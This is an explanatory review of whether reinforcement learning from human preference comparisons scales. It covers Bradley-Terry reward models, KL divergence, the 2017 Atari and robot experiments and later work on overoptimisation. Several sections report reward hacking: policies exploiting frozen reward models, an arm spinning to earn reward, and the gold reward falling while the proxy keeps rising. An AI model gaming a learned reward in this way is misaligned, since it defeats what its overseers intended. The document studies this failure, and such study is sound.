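# Does Learning Reward Functions from Human Comparisons Scale to Large Reinforcement Learning Systems?

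## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what scaling would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts in some setting, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a conversation, and receives a number, the reward, for what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. For large language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action.

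In reinforcement learning, someone has to supply the reward. A video game comes with a score, but most tasks people want done do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Anyone can see whether a table is clean, but it is not clear how to write a formula that computes this from a robot's sensor readings. A crude formula that counts dark pixels on the tabletop would give the same reward for throwing a white cloth over the crumbs as for cleaning them up.

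Much writing is like this too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different language models, and asks which is better. Most readers will prefer one without having a formula for what makes it better. People also can't always show the program what to do instead. For example, no one can demonstrate the right movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours.

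A person could reward each action directly, but learning a single game well can take thousands of hours of play. At the US minimum wage, which Christiano and colleagues used for their own cost estimates, watching 1,000 hours once would cost about $7,000, while the computing for one of their Atari runs cost about $25. They instead asked people about a small sample of the behaviour and trained a second neural network to predict the answers. This network, the reward model, then scored everything else, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. The approach is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues claimed to have given the first evidence that such techniques "can be economically scaled up to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning systems". The state of the art has moved a long way since. Whether the claim still holds depends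 on what "scaled up" and "economically" mean, and defining them requires understanding how the method works.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually asks people to compare two behaviours, because people find it much easier to be consistent about which is better than about how many points each deserves. One such judgement is a comparison, or label. Turning labels into scores takes an assumption about how scores and choices are related, and nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives behaviours A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

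$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two scores. The model predicts that A is chosen 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea.

As Lambert points out, the formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from two reward models can't be compared until someone puts them on a common scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by shifting each reward model's scores so that responses from the untrained starting policy averaged zero.

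Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that its predictions match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, and so predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picks B. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.27 if the person picks A and 0.73 if the person picks B, so a choice that contradicts the prediction has a larger effect on training.

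When people disagree, this loss cannot reach zero. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the best possible prediction is 73%, which gives an average loss of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50%. A single label on a close pair therefore carries very little information, which partly explains why label counts run into the thousands.

With video, the person compares two whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues defined a clip's score as the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps, so judgements about whole clips train a network that scores single steps. With text, developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number for the whole response.

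Bradley-Terry only approximates how people choose. It assumes the chance of a "wrong" choice approaches zero as the score difference grows, but people make mistakes at some steady rate, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowered the predicted agreement at a score difference of 5 from 99% to 94%. Circular preferences are a deeper problem. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Lambert lists such cycles among several reasons to doubt that one number can represent what people want; preferences also change over time, depend on how the question is asked, and combine qualities such as honesty, tone and length.

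### The training loop

In the training loop, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. People compare some pairs of the resulting behaviours. Researchers then refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far and use its new scores to continue training the policy. Christiano and colleagues ran these three processes at once. Developers of language models typically start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote, and then fit a reward model and train against it.

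Developers can choose how closely to couple labelling with training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. In offline RLHF, people label pairs of responses from the starting policy only, and the policy then trains against a finished reward model. In periodic RLHF, people label in rounds, each using responses from the latest policy. In online RLHF, the reward model and the policy both change a little after every small batch of labels (64 prompts in this paper). Fresh labels are preferable because, as the policy changes, it produces behaviour unlike anything in the old comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. But fresh labels are awkward to organise. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, which is much less often than online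 RLHF requires.

### How far the policy has moved

Anyone who trains against a reward model needs a measure of how much training has changed the policy. The usual one is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares the probabilities that the new policy π and the starting policy π₀ assign to each response y:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

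The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a policy began by giving each of two answers half the time and now gives the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. It is zero for identical policies and rises steeply when the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is more trustworthy.

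There is also a way to use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The policy's weights stay as they were, but the responses that come out follow a different distribution, and Gao and colleagues use an exact expression for its divergence from the original:

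$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-4 comes to 0.64 nats and best-of-64 to 3.2. This distance grows only logarithmically with n, so increasing it by drawing more samples soon becomes impractical. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* puts the n needed for 10 nats at around 60,000. Reinforcement learning reached that distance in OpenAI's work on summarisation.

KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation for comparing runs of one method, but a poor one for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

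Whichever method one uses, it raises the reward model's score, which is not the same as what people wanted. This score is the proxy reward, and the standard it is meant to track is the gold reward. In real training the gold reward is human judgement, which developers can sample but cannot compute for every response. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels, so the researchers could measure both rewards at any point in training. Optimising the proxy hard enough makes the gold reward start to fall, an effect known as overoptimisation. Even a reward model that matched human judges perfectly could still reward wrong answers, because people can prefer them.

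### What can grow

"Scaling" runs together several quantities, and good news about one of them need not carry over to the rest.

The policy can get larger. A larger policy usually starts out better, so it may have less to gain from a learned reward; it may also be better at finding behaviour that the reward model overrates. The reward model can grow separately. Gao and colleagues trained reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, against policies of 1.2 and 6 billion. A larger reward model probably predicts people's choices better, but whether it has to grow with the policy is much less clear. This affects how much compute training needs, because the reward model must score everything the policy produces during training.

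Scaling can also mean using more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used between several hundred and several thousand per task, and Asghari and colleagues went up to 200,000. The rate of improvement matters because, if every tenfold increase in labels brings the same improvement, the method keeps improving, but each step takes ten times as many labels as the one before. Asghari and colleagues observe that papers on new RLHF algorithms often plot results on a linear axis, which hides this pattern. In March 2026 they still called a systematic understanding of how performance grows with preference data "elusive".

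With both networks and all the labels fixed, a developer can still optimise harder by training for longer or raising n. This requires only more computing, and the gap between proxy and gold reward matters most here.

The last quantity is the length and difficulty of the behaviour that people judge. Spending more on hardware does not help much with this one, unlike the others. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips of one to two seconds, and an average answer took three to five seconds. With very short clips, the contractors spent most of that time working out what was happening. For longer clips, judging time rose roughly in proportion to length. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Comparing legal memos or large changes to a codebase takes far longer, and the person may get it wrong, so this could limit a method that scales well in every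 other respect.

Companies usually change all of these quantities at once when they release a new model, so separating their effects takes deliberate experiments. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. They then fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied first the number of labels, then the size of the policy.

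### What "economical" can mean

The resources required also have several parts. One is the number of labels per task. An Atari game is a clearly defined task, but a chat assistant has one reward model covering essays, code and medical questions, so it makes more sense to count labels per training run. The number depends as much on the procedure as on the task. With a simulated judge, the online method of Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what their offline version achieved with 200,000. Any estimate of how many comparisons a skill needs therefore applies only to a particular way of collecting and using them.

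The price per label has risen. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth $36, or less than a cent each. As of 2026, Lambert puts a single human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10. Part of the rise must come from the task, since comparing two long answers takes more time and skill than comparing two clips, and the 2017 figure was based on a notional minimum wage rather than a supplier's invoice. At the newer prices, the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller contract would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons, and buyers expect to discard some of the early batches. A label from an AI system costs under a cent but is not quite equivalent, since Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias.

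The remaining measure is label cost as a share of compute cost. In the 2017 Atari runs, labels cost $36 and computing cost $25. Christiano and colleagues took this rough balance to mean that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. A developer who today spent $5 million on labels and $100 million on computing would have a ratio of 5%. A lower ratio may mean that the developer is using labels more efficiently, but the ratio also falls when a developer stops relying on human comparisons and uses the computing for some other kind of reward. It therefore has to be interpreted together with what the labels achieved.

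There are several kinds of evidence on these questions. Where researchers know the true reward, as in games, they can hide it from the learner, train on comparisons and check the result, but these tasks never needed a learned reward. Simulated judges make labels nearly free and let researchers measure the gold reward exactly, but they leave out most of what is difficult about people. Theory gives bounds on how many comparisons suffice under assumptions such as Bradley-Terry. Studies of human judges test whether people can make the judgments the method requires. Developers' records cover real systems at full size, but the collection of human preferences is among the least documented parts of the work.

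## The 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, and later work in control

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mainly on tasks that already had a reward. They hid the reward during training, then used it to compare the resulting policy with one trained on the reward directly. The tasks were seven Atari games and eight control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which robots had to balance, reach, swim, hop, walk or run.

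To hide the reward, the researchers blacked out the score that Atari games display. They also removed the endings of episodes, because a simulation that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling matters. Without those endings, the policy had to learn this from the comparisons.

### How the 2017 system worked

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then saw pairs of clips and were told to "select the one in which better things happen". They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors working on Atari first played the game for five minutes.

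The reward model was an ensemble of three small networks. Each network learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their normalised scores. The ensemble also helped to choose which pairs of clips people compared. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and had each network predict which clip a person would prefer. It then sent people the pairs on which the predictions differed most, because labels for those pairs should, in principle, be the most informative.

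In the robot experiments, a quarter of the labels were for random movements by an untrained policy. The rest came during training, quickly at first and then more slowly. On Atari, the reward model was trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels for early play would not outweigh those for the policy's current play.

### Results by task

On the simulated robots, training with 700 human labels nearly matched training on the true reward. The researchers also tested simulated labels, which came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better "shaped", meaning that it rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success as well as success itself. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient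 as simulated ones, depending on the task, except on a robot called Ant, where human labels were clearly better. The instructions for Ant asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved a useful intermediate goal.

The Atari results were mixed. With simulated labels, the method matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, even with only 3,300 labels. It approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never reached that level. With 5,500 human labels per game, the method usually did about as well as it did with simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as it did with 40% fewer simulated labels.

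In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspect this is because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human labels worked better than training on the true reward. The score depends on overtaking other cars, which a policy acting at random hardly ever does, so ordinary reinforcement learning had very little reward to learn from. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy useful feedback much earlier.

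The experiments closest to the method's real purpose used tasks with no true reward function. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro car learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The evidence for these skills is video, not scores, and the researchers labelled the comparisons themselves.

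### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed one component at a time, using simulated labels. The most important result was that policies did poorly, and sometimes behaved bizarrely, when all the labels came at the start of training. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. One likely reason is that clips of a beginner contain many missed balls and few well-won points, so the reward model learns to penalize misses but not to reward scoring. Fresh labels would teach it to reward scoring once the policy could return the ball.

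Some of the more elaborate parts mattered less, and choosing pairs by disagreement hurt performance in some tasks. Using clips helped, because the robots would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same level with single frames.

The researchers also tried fitting the reward model to the exact true reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks this worked much worse, even though a number contains more information than a choice. This is probably because the rewards vary so much in size that they are hard for a network to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither approach was consistently better.

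### The cost sum

Christiano and colleagues based their claim that the method was economical on a short calculation in a footnote. They put the labour for 5,000 labels at $36 (five hours at the US minimum wage) and the computing at $25 (about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card). Halving the number of labels would have cut the total by 30%, and even free labels would have made the run only 2.4 times cheaper, which is why they saw diminishing returns in further savings on labels.

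That was right for a one-day run on one graphics card with clips that took a few seconds to judge, but it depends on the ratio of labeling cost to computing cost. If each comparison took ten minutes instead of four seconds, 5,000 labels would take more than 800 hours and cost about $6,000 at the same wage, so saving labels would matter a great deal. It would hardly matter if the computing cost grew a thousandfold and the labels stayed the same. The estimate also covers only one successful run and leaves out failed attempts and the researchers' time.

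### How strong the 2017 evidence is

Hiding a known reward let the researchers measure exactly how much performance a policy lost by learning from comparisons, which nobody can do for a chat assistant. The measurements are more reliable for simulated labels, because those results average five runs for the robots and three for Atari, while each human result is a single run. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal between runs, so the failure on Qbert and the win on Enduro could be partly luck, even though both have sensible explanations. An author gave the labels for two of the robots, and the learning curve on Hopper is irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

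The tasks were also easy to judge. The goal in the instructions for Swimmer was for the middle of the robot to move to the right as fast as possible, which very nearly describes its reward function. Experiments like this show that people can pass on a simple goal through comparisons. They provide less evidence about goals that are hard to state, for which the backflip is a better test. The reward model for the robots had just two layers of 64 units, so the results reveal little about networks with billions of weights.

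Christiano and colleagues used the standard reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, with mostly standard settings, on benchmarks that other researchers were using. In that sense, their 2017 claim about "state-of-the-art" systems was fair.

### Harder games and fewer labels

In some games, a policy trained from scratch never does anything good enough for a person to prefer. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed this by first training the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player. They then trained it against a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons. Some versions generated additional comparisons automatically by assuming that the expert's clips were better than the policy's early ones.

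Without the recordings, the policy made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration. With them, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and the policies outperformed humans at Pong and Enduro. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

Ibarz and colleagues also compared their scores with those of an earlier system by Hester and colleagues (2018), which used the same algorithm and the same recordings but trained on the true reward. The learned-reward scores below come from training with simulated labels, so human error does not affect them.

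| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned reward, since labels covered less than 1% of the play and the true reward covered all of it. But the method showed a real weakness in Seaquest, where the policy never learned to surface its submarine for air. This was partly because removing the episode endings left little penalty for running out of air, and partly because comparisons are bad at conveying the size of differences. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 in the same way as it loses to a clip worth 100, so even with a perfect judge, a reward model learns the order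 of outcomes more easily than how much they differ.

Human judges introduced problems that simulated labels did not. Human labels did better than simulated ones only in Beamrider, and they did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the restart gave an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. The judges also mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. In simulations, that error rate did little damage in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

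In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tried to reduce the number of labels needed. The 2017 system learned only from recent behaviour, since older behaviour carried scores from an outdated reward model. Lee and colleagues kept all the policy's past behaviour and rescored it whenever the reward model changed. They also trained the policy before collecting any labels, rewarding it for reaching situations unlike those it had seen. The first clips that people judged therefore showed varied and fairly coherent movement instead of random twitching.

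With 1,400 simulated labels, this method matched training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks, averaged over ten runs. A version of the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. In separate experiments with human labels, Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. At the 2017 pace, 50 comparisons take about four minutes. The authors were again the judges and the evidence is again video, so the exact ratio does not mean much. Still, the reduction in comparisons is large, and it came from using the policy's experience better, with no extra work for the people labeling.

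Lee and colleagues also give an example of why human labels might be useful when a reward already exists. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

How to choose the pairs remained unclear. Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting them by disagreement was no better than picking at random, and dropped the method. In *PEBBLE*, selecting uncertain pairs helped on the most complex of the locomotion tasks but not on the two simpler ones. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) tried to get more information from each answer by asking the judge how strongly they preferred a clip. They report higher rewards on simulated robots, and up to 30% fewer human inputs when a second model predicted some of the answers. However, their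 simulated judge calculated the strength of its preference from the true reward of the better clip, information that a real person could not supply nearly as precisely.

### Reusing a reward model

Using one reward model to train many policies would reduce the number of labels needed per policy. In these experiments, however, a reward model that had trained one policy well often could not train a second.

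Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies from scratch. The new policies never did significantly better than the originals, although learning from a finished reward model should have been easier, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. The researchers saw persistent exploitation of the reward model only when it was frozen. While labelling continued, people could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared.

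McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied this more systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using a simulated running robot and simulated labels. They varied how long the original policy trained while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but made the reward model worse at training a new policy. They think this is because a strong policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour that every new policy starts with.

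In a second experiment, the policy had to stay in one of two rooms. The reward model had seen little of the other room and sometimes gave high scores there by accident. This made new policies trained on a single reward network unreliable, and some got almost no true reward. With an ensemble of five networks, the accidental high scores mostly averaged out, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed the same with or without the ensemble, so the usual test would have missed the difference. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in such small settings may not help at a larger scale.

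Newer work is somewhat more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward function instead of learning one from scratch. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new policies trained on the corrected rewards could reach near-optimal performance. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when training of the new policy ran much longer than training had during the repair. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fit a reward model now and train policies on it with more computing power later.

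### High accuracy, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen can fail badly as a way to detect faults. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. The reward models predicted the test comparisons very well, but the policies trained on them performed poorly.

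| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon backwards, towards the face, therefore correlated with success, and the reward model learned to reward backward movement itself. The policy then scored highest by moving the spoon past the mouth to behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement correlated slightly with success, so the arm folded up and spun. The learned reward rated these policies above ones that did the task properly, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in policy training.

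Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Larger reward networks did not reliably improve policies either. In one case, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the kind of behaviour in the comparisons, but further from it on the behaviour that the policy moved towards in training. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the full set of comparisons. Removing irrelevant inputs usually helped more, but this requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant.

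The 52,326 comparisons were every possible pairing of just 324 recorded attempts, so they were far less varied than their number suggests. They were also collected before policy training, which Christiano and colleagues had already found to work badly. Tien and colleagues therefore tried adding new comparisons in 50 rounds, each with ten attempts by the latest policy, but the policies still did poorly.

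This result is hard to reconcile with the 2017 experiments, in which a reaching task needed only 700 labels. Tien and colleagues compared whole attempts instead of short clips, used one reward network instead of three, gave the network extra inputs, and started from a noisy expert's behaviour instead of random movement. Any of these differences could be responsible. The result does at least mean that collecting labels during training is not enough by itself.

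### Longer episodes in a simulated house

In the experiments with human labels described so far, people judged at most about two seconds of behaviour at a time. At DeepMind, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) used five-minute episodes in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A person and a computer-controlled character shared a simulated house, and the person asked the character questions or gave it instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. These requests were open-ended, so nobody could write a reward function for them in advance.

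Comparing two such episodes makes little sense when they involve different rooms, requests and conversations. Even two episodes that begin identically soon diverge. So the researchers asked people to watch one episode and mark the moments when the character made progress or went wrong. If someone marked progress between two moments, the reward model treated this as a preference for the later moment over the earlier one. It gave each moment a score U and learned from these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward for each step was then the change in score:

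$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

where x_t is everything seen and said up to time t. Picking up the right object should raise the score, and dropping it on the floor should lower it.

The character first learned by imitating people and then trained on this reward. In live tests, people judged 89% of its interactions successful, which was 93% of the rate humans achieved in the same role. It also did better than a character trained only by imitation that had more than twice as many parameters. Other versions, trained on hand-coded rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but badly with real people, which is good evidence that the learned reward contained something the hand-coded ones lacked.

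Abramson and colleagues also tested networks from 5 million to 165 million parameters, and performance rose with every increase in size. They enlarged all the networks together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger reward model or a larger policy was responsible. They also ran the whole process twice on a tower-building task, collecting 55,000 episodes in the first round and 66,000 in the second. The character improved with each round, and after the second it scored higher than humans on that task.

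This work required far more human labor than the 2017 experiments. The researchers collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 30,000 hours of recorded play. If reviewing an episode took as long as the episode itself, the reviewing would cost more than $200,000 at the 2017 minimum wage, compared with $36 for an afternoon's work in 2017. That estimate excludes the time people spent taking part in the episodes. But one reward model covered a huge range of requests, so the cost per skill could still be modest.

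The gains were also larger for movement than for answering questions. According to the paper, people tend to mark what is visible at the moment. A step that usually looks like a mistake will therefore get negative marks even where it is the only way to reach the goal, and the character may learn to avoid it.

### Real robots in 2026

Practice on a physical robot also takes time and labor. A simulated robot can make millions of attempts overnight, but a real arm is limited by how fast it can move, and someone has to put the objects back. The usual kind of reinforcement learning needs a constant supply of new attempts, and Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) consider it too inefficient for physical robots in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*.

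They also changed the question people answer. In a task like setting a table, one attempt may be faster and another more careful, and neither is obviously better overall. Their annotators instead name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and say which attempt is better on each. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as input and scores attempts on that quality. The policy then learns to reproduce all the recorded attempts, good and bad, given their scores. To get good behaviour, one sets the policy's input scores high.

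This method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used a simple success signal or a single overall preference, across four tasks on a real robot arm and two in simulation. The tasks included folding shorts and putting toast on a plate. So comparisons can work on real hardware, although people had to answer several questions about each pair, and the policy did not learn by reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

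The reward model normally has to estimate how much credit each step in a clip deserves. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that these estimates are unreliable and train the policy on whole segments instead, with better results on simulated robots. *OHP-RL* (2026) replaces clip comparisons with human interventions. It treats a person's intervention to correct the robot as a preference and uses it alongside an ordinary task reward.

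Label counts in this field have not necessarily grown much. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses 500 to 1,000 simulated comparisons per task, about as many as the simulated robots needed in 2017. The big exception is *Robometer* (2026), in which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a general reward model for robots on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The reward model builds on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text). In experiments on real robots, policies that used the reward model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative.

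Liang and colleagues generated comparisons among their million recordings automatically instead of asking people to make them. They paired an expert's demonstration with a failed attempt, a recording that matches the instruction with a recording of another task, or a video with a version that runs partly backwards. The reward model also learned to estimate how far along a task was, using demonstrations in which progress rises steadily from start to finish. The comparisons can be generated automatically because, for tasks like moving an object into a bowl, a completed demonstration is plainly better than a failure. This method would have been less useful for Hopper's backflip, where there was no demonstration to start from.

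## Experiments on optimising too hard against a learned reward

A chat assistant has no true reward to check a policy against, so tracking small changes in quality at many points in many training runs would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced these judgements with scores from their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model, and much of the later work on overoptimisation copies their design.

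### A reward model as the judge

The gold reward model came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model from OpenAI. For each prompt, the starting policy wrote two responses, and the response with the higher gold score always got the label "better". Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies alone, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

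One prompt was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy had 12 million. Out of 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a sentence about tornadoes and flying debris highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. A larger search is more likely to turn up a response that the proxy badly overrates.

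Results for a single prompt are erratic. Among 30,000 responses to one riddle, the winning one was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. But averaged over many prompts, the scores change smoothly as optimisation increases. The gold reward rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the gold reward for each method of optimisation. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

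$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, on a scale where the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. α describes how quickly optimisation helps at the start, and β describes how strongly it hurts later. Their values depend on the reward model and the method.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, so

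$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The gain then peaks at 0.625 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Far fewer samples give most of this gain, with 0.49 from 16 samples and 0.59 from 100. The gain falls slowly after the peak and is still 0.58 at 60,000 samples. A more robust reward model with half the β would give 0.94 with the same 1,400 samples. Its peak would be at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples, so in practice nobody would reach it.

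For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Because β is inside an exponent, small improvements in the reward model matter a lot. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 55 nats with a gain of 0.74. Lowering β by 10%, to 0.09, moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain to 0.93. These coefficients are only illustrative, but this sensitivity gives developers a reason to measure β before a long training run.

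Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the result well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because they chose it after seeing the full curves. That formula also can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

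### Model size, data and the KL penalty

The peak gold reward rose smoothly with the size of the proxy. In the reinforcement learning runs, α could stay the same for every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters brought a similar improvement. This is encouraging for scaling the reward model, although a larger model needs more compute to score each response during training.

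With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged across model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons once and 0.684 after training on the same 2,000 four times. With 8,000 different comparisons it fell to 0.655, so more training on the same labels was no substitute for new ones. Above the threshold, more data helped every reward model, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold, though Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI.

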